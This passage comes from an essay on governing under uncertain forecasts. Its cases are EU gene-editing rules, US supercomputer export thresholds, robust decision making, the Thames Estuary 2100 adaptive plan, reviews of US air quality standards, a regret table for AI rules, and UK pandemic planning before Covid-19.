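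The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the rules for genetically modified organisms will no longer apply to them. All other edited plants go into category 2 and stay under those rules, with some adjustments to the risk assessment.

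| Plant | Rules until July 2028 | Rules after July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful mutation arises naturally | Ordinary plant rules | Ordinary plant rules |
| Laboratory makes the same small mutation by editing | Risk assessment and authorisation | Ordinary plant rules, once officials verify category 1 status |
| Laboratory edits the plant to tolerate a weedkiller | Risk assessment and authorisation | Category 2, with authorisation |
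| Laboratory inserts a gene from a bacterium | Risk assessment and authorisation | No change |

Legislators set numerical limits to decide whether a plant could have arisen without editing. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of the DNA code, or delete any number of them. A developer may make at most three such changes in any protein-coding stretch of DNA. The whole plant may have no more than 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes, so a plant with two copies can have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, can have 120. Separate conditions cover longer insertions that breeders could have introduced by crossing.

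Weedkiller-tolerant plants are excluded from category 1 because legislators worry about how farmers would use them. Careless use of the weedkiller can breed resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, however the breeder produced the trait. Plants that make a known insecticide are also excluded, since the insecticide may harm pollinators.

Seed companies wanted the EU's new product-based rules for gene editing, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), while campaign groups call them a backdoor deregulation. The disagreement is about whether a plant with DNA similar to a conventional plant's carries a similar risk. Legislators argue that it does. A sceptic can reply that deleting a single gene may change a plant a great deal, though conventional breeders can cause the same deletion with much less oversight. Concerns about what the plant does apply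 to both methods, and neither the old law nor the new one deals with them consistently.

The legislators did not conclude that the original fear was groundless. They kept transgenic plants under the old rules, saw no sign that those rules needed to change, and left animals, fungi and microorganisms out of the new rules because less is known about them.

The early European rules were timely, since they were in force well before genome editing arrived. They were less well targeted, because they regulated a method when people were worried about a hazard. It is hard to estimate how much they held back plant breeding, since nobody can count the crops that breeders never tried to develop. Their worst failing was that they were hard to correct. American officials could loosen their guidelines step by step, but changing the European rules required a court case, a study, a proposal and a vote by two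 institutions.

The new law does require planned revision. The Commission must report three to seven years after the first decision under the law and carry out a full evaluation two or three years after that report, so the first evaluation could come five to ten years after the first decision. Ten years would be a long wait, since genome editing made the 2001 directive out of date in less than two decades.

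### Speed limits for exported computers

In the early days of export controls on supercomputers, only a few of these machines existed, and American firms made almost all of them. The United States and its allies had restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc since 1949, and in 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate supercomputer sales. Powerful computers help engineers design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions. Officials expected the dangerous machines to remain rare and expected to be able to identify them by speed.

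US export officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and an exporter needed a licence for any machine above the limit. In 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which could buy freely, to countries such as Iran and Libya, which could buy almost nothing. The hard cases were about 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where a computer might end up in a weapons laboratory.

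The limits for those countries and the general limits that preceded the tiers appear below. They come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and GAO's audits.

| Announced | Largest computer allowed without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones from early 2000 |
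| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The January 2001 rule was the sixth revision since 1993, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

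Some computers still reached military sites. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons centre at Arzamas-16, and moved them to a commercial site only after two years of negotiations. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and went back to the United States in 1997.

In November 1997 Congress made the limits harder to change. An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of the 50 countries, even to a civilian buyer. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the defence, energy, state and arms control agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, the exporter needed a licence if any of them objected in writing within ten days. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit only after sending Congress a report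 on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, then waiting six months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Congress wanted time to check the President's reasoning, which is a fair aim, but the six-month wait guaranteed that the new limit would be out of date when it took effect. If computers double in speed every year and the President sets the limit at the speed of an ordinary office machine, the ordinary machine will be about 41 per cent faster six months later. With a 60-day wait, it will be about 12 per cent faster.

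In October 1999 a single Motorola chip was rated at 2,469 MTOPS and a single AMD chip at 2,130, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), so a computer with one ordinary processor counted as a high-performance machine. The President had asked in July to raise the notification level to 6,500, but the change did not take effect until early 2000. Lewis, a critic of export controls, recalls in *H200* a 1999 commercial that showed a "dangerous" Mac surrounded by tanks. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

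The paperwork had little effect. Officials approved 4,092 computers for export to the sensitive countries from November 1997 to August 1999, and only 141 of them needed a licence. Congress had also ordered inspections after delivery for every computer above the notification level. By January 2002 inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them to check machines that were now too slow to need controls. Chinese authorities were also refusing access to some advanced computers.

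Officials tried to keep the limits ahead of the market by basing them on what manufacturers told them they would soon be selling. The July 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS was just above the 12,251 that Intel expected from an eight-processor computer in 2000. In August 2000 the administration chose 28,000 because it expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available in early 2001.

An earlier export limit had lagged the market and caught desktop computers, but the one set in 2002 ran ahead of it because of a mistaken forecast. The Bush administration told Congress that powerful computers, mainly ones that could use 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, would flood the market early that year. It raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, the rating of one such computer, as IT World Canada's *GAO* recounts. GAO later found that the flood "has not materialized". Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest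 backer, had released no server with more than 16 of the chips, and only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had a 32-processor system, according to IT World Canada. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis.

Even accurate forecasts of chip speeds would have left a second problem. Officials licensed individual machines, while engineers were learning to link many cheap ones into a cluster that worked on a single task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit stood at 28,000. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a restricted country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". The error was about what drove computing power, which came from connecting computers as well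 as from making them faster.

GAO concluded that the system was ineffective. It also found MTOPS unreliable because the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or moved it between parts. Actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The speed limit had also stopped measuring danger. The executive branch reported in 1999 that it could not find any speed below which computers had no significant military use. People had designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. Officials therefore set the limits by what they thought they could still control, and the limits followed the market. A study for the defence and commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's August 2000 report discussed only 22. The same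 study did not identify which countries could use the machines for which weapons, because the government had not collected the information.

Some evidence supported the export limits on computers. GAO's 1999 audit found that American companies and their partners dominated the world market in mid-range and large computers, so foreign buyers had fewer alternatives than the White House implied. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because without the right software, staff must schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the poor state of its technology suggested that the older controls had worked. Export limits probably work better when a few allied countries make the product and it is hard to copy. By the late 1990s, only the largest computers met both conditions.

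As early as 1995, a Stanford study for the commerce and defence departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor benchmark because the technology was spreading so fast. In 2000 GAO recommended that an expert panel study alternatives. The two departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but supplied no evidence when GAO asked for it. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented. Meanwhile, officials promised in *High Performance Computers* to review the limits every six months so that they would not cover mass-market goods.

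The law was harder to change. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls but had to keep them because Congress required them. In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It measures how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on long numbers with decimal points, and gives some types of processor more weight than others. The United States then had to write the new measure into its own regulations, while the 1997 act still referred to MTOPS. Ten years after the Stanford study, the new measure was still a fixed number applied to individual machines.

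By then the controls affected very little trade. In the 2005 fiscal year the Commerce Department approved 13 licence applications for high-performance computers, worth nearly $4.4 million, out of about $46.5 billion in computer exports. The burden had been greater earlier, when companies and inspectors were processing thousands of ordinary machines. Lewis argues that the restrictions did more harm strategically, by encouraging China to build its own chip industry. That is plausible, but China had other reasons to want one, and Lewis doesn't separate their influence from that of the controls.

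The difficulty has returned with the limits the United States placed on AI chip sales to China in 2022 and 2023, and it bears on AI laws with training-computation thresholds. For CSET's *A Growing Yard*, researchers at the Georgetown University centre checked more than 900 AI chip products against the limits and found that some general-purpose processors had crossed them, probably without officials intending it, because designers had added units for AI arithmetic. Three Tachyum processors and a Tesla chip may need a full licence for sale to China, and 13 Intel server processors may need an expedited one. The researchers expected more processors to cross the limits and thought American designers could easily disable the AI units and keep selling.

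## Methods for acting on forecasts that may be wrong, 1990s to 2010s

American officials set each export limit by guessing how fast ordinary computers would soon be, and they had to make a new decision to correct each wrong guess. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, people in other fields worked out ways to depend less on such guesses. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, in which analysts test a plan against many possible futures to find those in which it fails. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, working on Dutch water management, developed adaptive pathways, in which planners decide in advance which signs will make them change course. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American examples of planned revision, which the EU's new law on edited plants also requires.

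### Robust decision making

Analysts usually advise a government by making their best forecast and recommending a plan that suits it. Officials who trust the forecast too much choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong, while those who distrust it argue about it and may not choose a plan at all. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe reversing the analysis so that it starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast.

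Analysts start with a plan, often the existing one, and ask the people responsible for it what would count as failure. The analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, so that each run represents one possible future. They look for conditions that the failed runs have in common. The planners change the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again to see whether the improvement is worth the trouble.

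In 2007 RAND examined a 25-year plan for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency had written the plan two years earlier, without considering climate change, to raise its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent. The analysts tested it in 200 futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and whether the agency met its own targets. The managers defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures.

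Costs got that high only when rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well.

The managers then asked which measures they needed at once and which could wait. RAND modelled a version of the plan with the same early steps and a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set threshold, the agency would take corrective action. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose to start some extra recycling and water storage early as well, which cut the failures to 25. Taking every early measure would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

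Nobody knew how likely each future was, so the count of 120 does not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. The drop from 120 to 30 also depends on managers making the five-yearly check and acting on it. A computer model applies its threshold every time, but a real water board with customers who dislike higher bills might not.

In RAND's second example, officials may not have noticed that they were making a forecast. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed to compensate insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found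 that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it might have done so without RAND's analysis.

The two-axis scenario grid requires planners to pick the two most important uncertainties before they have tested anything. Robust decision making addresses this weakness by using tests to find out which uncertainties matter. Like scenarios, the method will still miss any factor that nobody thought to include, and it also needs a model that people trust. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, extended it to sustainable development, where the relationships are much less certain than those in a water system. Applying it to a new technology would present the same difficulty,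 since there would be few past data to check the model against.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

A flood wall works only up to a certain water level. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) uses "tipping point" for the conditions in which a measure stops meeting its objective, and "sell-by date" for when those conditions arrive. A wall that protects a town until the sea has risen half a metre might last until 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another, but the tipping point is half a metre in both. Planners need only a rough sell-by date, such as 50 years away, give or take 10.

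Planners first define success and identify where present policy will fall short of it. They then list possible measures and estimate when each will stop being adequate. They combine the measures into sequences, drop those that make no sense, and choose a few they prefer. For each of these, they choose early signs to watch, called signposts, and set triggers for action. Finally, they separate what can wait from what must happen now, including small steps that keep later options open.

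Haasnoot and colleagues draw the sequences like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where planners can change lines. In their illustration, the current policy stops working after four years, and planners must choose among four measures. Measures A and D last the whole century in every scenario, while B lasts only about five years. Measure C lasts the century in every scenario but one, in which planners must change to another line. Since A and D may be expensive, a scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route. Choosing C is risky, but planners know beforehand how it could fail and what they would do next.

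The map also helps planners avoid dead ends. The IJsselmeer, a large lake, stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands, and Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that its current management will be adequate for about 30 years. If the government installs huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level as the sea rises, the government can no longer store extra water by letting the lake rise. They greatly simplified the case and offer it as an illustration.

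The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used adaptive pathways in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London, first published with partners in 2012. The estuary's 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates protect 1.42 million people, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade. The most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London. *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that engineers designed the barrier to last until 2030 and to withstand an event expected once in 1,000 years.

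The plan fixes how high the walls must be at each stage but lets the dates change. The Agency brings the work forward if the sea rises faster than expected and postpones it if the sea rises more slowly, so a forecast error in timing doesn't change the design of the next stage. The Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the walls, and updates the whole plan every ten years.

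One trigger is how often staff close the Barrier. They close it when a tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream, so closures will become more frequent as the sea rises. Each closure blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance. The Agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The plan requires higher walls upstream before closures reach that limit, so that staff can leave the gates open on more tides.

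The yearly number of closures is a noisy signal. Staff closed the Barrier 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but more than five times in only seven other years between its opening in 1982 and mid-2020. A trigger based on a single year's count would have fired decades too early. The average over the ten years to mid-2014 was at most 14, but an average reacts slowly to a real change. In 2021 the Agency still could not find a statistically significant rise in closures, so it uses projected tide levels to estimate when closures will reach the limit.

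Sea level shows a clearer trend. At Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The Agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest of the official 2018 projections. This averages just over 10 millimetres a year, so the Agency is assuming the rise will keep accelerating.

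The first full update, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, changed two of the main dates:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

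The date for raising the upstream walls was set 15 years earlier, partly because the Agency had adopted the higher projection and partly because new measurements gave a higher starting level for spring tides. Officials could make this correction without a court case or an act of Parliament. The Agency also found that the options for the Barrier had become much closer in costs and benefits, so it dropped its preference for two of them and kept them all open.

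Adaptive planning still requires forecasting. The Environment Agency wants to choose an option for the Thames Barrier by 2040 so that it has time for planning, approval and construction before 2070. It must therefore act on a projection of the sea level 30 years ahead. Adaptive planners can postpone a decision only while enough time remains to complete the work.

The plan is also weaker than a binding rule. The Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 act lets the Agency repair neglected defences and recover the cost from the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences.

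Even the reviews have run slightly late. The Environment Agency promised the updated plan for 2022 but published it in April 2023. It scheduled the next monitoring review for 2025, but its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2023) page did not carry a summary until August 2026. These delays matter little because the nearest deadline for raising walls is 2040.

The hardest part is still untested: whether a government will pay for a new barrier when the plan calls for one. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge a broader problem, citing earlier planning researchers who argued that following a single plan over time cannot prove a method works unless a rival plan runs alongside it. London has only one estuary, so it cannot run two plans side by side.

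### Planned revision of American air standards

Thames planners can change their own document, but rules usually stay as they are until someone makes the effort to reopen them. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, argues that an agency's cost-benefit analysis can at best calibrate a rule when it is adopted. Later, knowledge of the risks grows and technology gets cheaper, but pressure from regulated firms and competing priorities keep the agency from revisiting the rule.

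In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) count a programme as planned adaptation if officials have committed beforehand to re-evaluate a policy and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 American initiatives that were supposed to keep rules up to date, and only five met both conditions. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff could not recall using them to change any. Six other initiatives were policy statements promising a review every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened.

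They consider the air quality standards the most developed example. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants, and in 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a new scientific review of each limit every five years. Legislators added this requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate versions of the bill.

A review begins when EPA research staff summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside scientists checks that the summary is up to date. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the EPA only after this check. Keeping the scientists apart from the policy officials makes it harder to bend the evidence towards a preferred limit. All five programmes that met the test have some separation of this kind.

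The reviews corrected an error about which particles were most dangerous. Regulators first worried about visible black smoke and limited the total weight of particles in the air. Later studies linked the worst effects to smaller particles, so the EPA changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress increased funding for particle research, which led to a ten-year programme meant to inform the coming reviews. By one estimate, preventing illness and early death from particles accounted for 90 per cent of the benefits of clean air rules, and those rules accounted for about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation. If both figures are right, this one standard produced about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

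McCray and colleagues report that the EPA often missed the five-year deadline over the following decades, and that several reviews began only after hostile lawsuits led to court orders. They give no count of late reviews, but they mention that the EPA had changed the particle standard three times since 1980, a period of almost 30 years in which a strict schedule would have required five or six reviews. A review can end without a change, so the comparison is only a rough guide. They also suggest that five years may be shorter than the science requires.

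The lawsuits are a reason to put the schedule into law. When the EPA was late, someone could sue, and a judge could order it to start. Nobody could do much about the policy statements. Reviews also need funding. American scientists used to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years, but regular core funding ended in 1995, and reviews now happen when someone assembles enough sponsors.

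Air safety officials respond to events rather than acting on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the regulators. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight and critics alleged that officials had resisted the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them. This approach works well for crashes, which are easy to notice, but less well for hazards that build up unseen.

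Planned revision has few supporters in practice. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. An agency that reverses a decision can look weak, and it is awkward to punish a firm for breaking a rule that may soon disappear. McCray and colleagues suspect that firms would rather have a poor but stable rule than one that keeps changing, and that campaigners fear being outspent if they have to contest the same rule every five years. These drawbacks affect everyone the rule covers, even if the forecast behind it turns out to be correct.

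### A regret table

Numbers, even invented ones, make it easier to compare the benefits and drawbacks of revising a rule. Suppose a government expects a new technology to become dangerous in about five years, but progress could be slower or faster. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants AI rules to remain usable in much the same scenarios.

The government could pass a fixed early rule that suits the forecast. It could also plan with scenarios alone and write a rule after harm appears. Or it could pass a provisional rule, with light duties now and triggers that tighten them when a measurable sign of danger appears. The table gives the total loss from each response, counting the harm and the cost of the rule, with the regret in brackets.

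| Response | Slow progress | As forecast | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed early rule | 30 (28) | 10 (0) | 60 (15) | 28 |
| Scenarios only, rule written afterwards | 2 (0) | 40 (30) | 100 (55) | 55 |
| Provisional rule with triggers | 10 (8) | 15 (5) | 45 (0) | 8 |

If progress is slow, the smallest possible loss is 2, so the fixed rule's loss of 30 gives a regret of 28. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should choose the provisional rule. That rule has the smallest loss only when progress is fast, but its loss is never far above the smallest. The fixed rule is the best choice if the forecast is right, but it wastes money when progress is slow and is too weak when progress is fast.

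If the trigger fires late, officials notice the fast progress only after much of the harm has happened, and the provisional rule's loss in that future rises from 45 to 90.

| Response | Slow progress | As forecast | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed early rule | 30 (28) | 10 (0) | 60 (0) | 28 |
| Scenarios only, rule written afterwards | 2 (0) | 40 (30) | 100 (40) | 40 |
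| Provisional rule with a late trigger | 10 (8) | 15 (5) | 90 (30) | 30 |

The fixed rule now has the smallest maximum regret, although its losses have not changed. Its regret in the fast future has dropped from 15 to zero because no other option does better there.

The margin is narrow, at 28 against 30, and the fixed rule would lose its lead if the loss from a late trigger were 87 instead of 90. But other criteria give the same answers. The provisional rule has the lowest average loss across the three futures and the smallest worst-case loss if the trigger is timely, while the fixed rule does better on both measures if the trigger is late.

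The largest regret does not reflect how likely the trigger is to be late. If it were late one time in three, the provisional rule's average loss with fast progress would be 60, the same as the fixed rule's. If the trigger instead fired needlessly during slow progress and raised the loss there from 10 to 30, the provisional rule's largest regret would be 28, the same as the fixed rule's, even with a timely response to fast progress.

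The case for triggers therefore depends on timely detection. Officials need a sign that they can measure without too many false alarms and that appears early enough for them to finish the response before the harm arrives. Someone must also be required to look for it and act on it. A trigger that starts a vaccine contract needs a much faster signal than one that starts work on a river wall.

How often officials should reassess a hazard depends on how fast it changes. At the recent rate, the sea at Southend rises about 18 millimetres between the Environment Agency's five-yearly checks. Computers that double in speed every year, as the export limits roughly did, become 32 times faster in five years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing AI policy, but warn that even annual assessments will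 be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

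## Pandemic preparedness before and during Covid-19, 2003 to 2024

Pandemics are a hard test of whether officials can notice that events have departed from a plan and act on it. British officials rehearsed for outbreaks repeatedly from 2003, and American officials held a four-day national exercise in August 2019, about four months before a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases appeared in Wuhan. Most of this work concerned influenza, not a coronavirus. That mismatch explains some of what went wrong in 2020, but officials already had lists of many of the other problems.

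### Two scenarios and the gap between them

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the UK government ranked an influenza pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of one in any year was about 3 per cent, because there had been three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 26 per cent.

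Planners prepared for a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning a challenging but plausible version of each risk. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, gives the figures they used in 2019 for two infectious disease scenarios. In one, influenza made 32.8 million people ill, half the population, and killed 820,000. In the other, a new disease that was not influenza made 2,000 people ill and killed 200.

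The smaller figures came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 and caused one confirmed infection in the UK. In 2013 an expert committee advised that a new disease of this sort was likely to emerge, but declined to estimate how large the outbreak would be. The health department still used SARS as its only model. Hallett calls this a significant error because it implied that an outbreak of a disease other than influenza would stay small.

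The planners left countermeasures out of the influenza figure because their effect was hard to predict, but for a disease other than influenza they assumed that basic contact tracing, or finding the people a patient may have infected, would stop the outbreak. They expected that disease to kill one in ten people who fell ill, compared with one in forty who caught influenza, so their estimate of only 200 deaths from it depended on the tracing. If the disease had spread despite the tracing and made 1 per cent of the population ill, the same ratio would have given about 65,000 deaths.

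| | Contact tracing contains it | It spreads through the population |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Planners thought this almost impossible | 820,000 deaths |
| Another new disease | 200 deaths | No scenario |

Covid-19 was a kind of pandemic that the plans had not covered. Several witnesses told the inquiry that it was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this. SARS and the deadlier MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already spread between countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) listed both among the diseases most in need of research in 2017 and 2018, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" to stand for an infection not yet known.

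Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the risk assessments, defended having so few scenarios, saying that officials could not reasonably plan for everything and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly. Using several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the unit had.

That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted dozens of scenarios, but one more would have filled the gap. A better argument for Hammond's position is that departments never finished the work required by the influenza scenario, so a second pandemic scenario might only have added to the unfinished work.

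Hallett found five flaws in the risk assessments:

- Planners relied on one pandemic scenario and paid too much attention to how likely it was.
- They planned for the sick and the dead and hardly considered how to stop a disease from spreading.
- They treated emergencies one at a time and did not ask what the response might set off. Lockdown partly explains a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020, and no risk assessment had covered it.
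- They neglected long-term weaknesses such as poor health and poverty. Two experts who checked 12 exercises for the inquiry found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the risks to what the country could actually do, such as how many people it could test.

Government scientists had raised some of these points. Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told the Prime Minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment unevenly to prevent emergencies, and repeated this to officials twice in 2014. Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not capture links between risks well enough. Hammond agreed to explore the matter, but Covid-19 arrived within months.

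### A strategy for coping with deaths

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, after an influenza pandemic in 2009 and 2010 that was much milder than planners had feared. Much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment went unused. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response, thought it proportionate and effective, but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. She also reported concern that people were treating the reasonable worst-case scenario as a prediction. Hallett concludes that the mild pandemic gave governments a false sense of security.

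Something similar happened in the United States. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Insurance Journal, in *Federal-State Pandemic Training Focused on Flu, Not New Virus* (2020), that planning done in the mid-2000s helped during the 2009 pandemic. But planning largely stalled when that pandemic proved less serious than feared and governments were cutting budgets. The national stockpile also shrank. Preparations that go unused in a mild year look wasteful, which makes them easy to cut before a severe one.

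British officials assumed in the 2011 strategy that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that comes to:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The UK's stated aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks of a pandemic. Perhaps half of them would come within three weeks, or 5,000 to 7,500 a day at the peak. When officials described the UK as well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale.

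The UK's pandemic strategy assumed it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus in its country of origin or when it reached the UK. Healthy people were expected to carry on with their normal lives as far as possible and follow official advice voluntarily. The strategy reserved legal compulsion for extreme circumstances, a preference the government reaffirmed in 2017. Ministers had in effect decided in advance against binding rules, so nobody worked out what those rules should contain.

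Hancock told the inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. If Hancock is right, the UK would have been in trouble even in an influenza pandemic. Hancock has a personal stake in the argument, because he ran the department for 18 months before the pandemic without changing the doctrine, and Hallett counts him among those responsible.

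Officials had believed that a plan for influenza would work for other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". From 2008 to 2019 the risk assessments also mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but did not receive it, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed. She did receive two interim plans, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014, but public health agencies had written them to cover only their own work.

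When Covid-19 arrived, ministers dropped the strategy instead of adapting it. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, said lockdown was devised in real time, with no guidelines on when to use it or what it should achieve.

The Treasury had no plan for a pandemic either. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. He argued that healthy public finances mattered more, since a plan is no use to a government that cannot pay for it. This argument for general capacity over specific foresight has some force, given that government spending on Covid-19 is expected to pass £376 billion. Hallett agrees that a prescriptive plan would have had limited use, but thinks the Treasury could still have set out its main options for pandemics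 of different kinds and severities.

The 2011 strategy did badly on the test of aim because it offered ministers no way of slowing the disease. It bound nobody, so they could easily discard it, but this helped little because they had nothing to replace it with. Officials had also failed to correct it earlier, although they recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh".

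### Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for a coronavirus

In February 2016 English health officials rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three imaginary patients who went into hospital with MERS symptoms, and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, whether to use hotels and what the law allowed. The exercise produced 12 actions.

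Six years later someone asked, under the Freedom of Information Act, what had become of them. The UK Health Security Agency (2022), which had taken over the health protection work of Public Health England, went through the list. Its answers fall into three groups of four:

| Answer | Actions |
|---|---|
| Not within Public Health England's remit | A video on protective equipment; a protocol for quick clinical trials; guidelines for rationing scarce treatments; a paper on communicating with NHS staff |
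| Done, or covered by published guidance | A laboratory test for MERS; a plan for taking samples in the community; a definition of high-risk contacts; questions and answers for contacts |
| Met in some other way | A paper on South Korea's outbreak; a summary of lessons from Ebola; a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation; a live system for collecting data from contacts |

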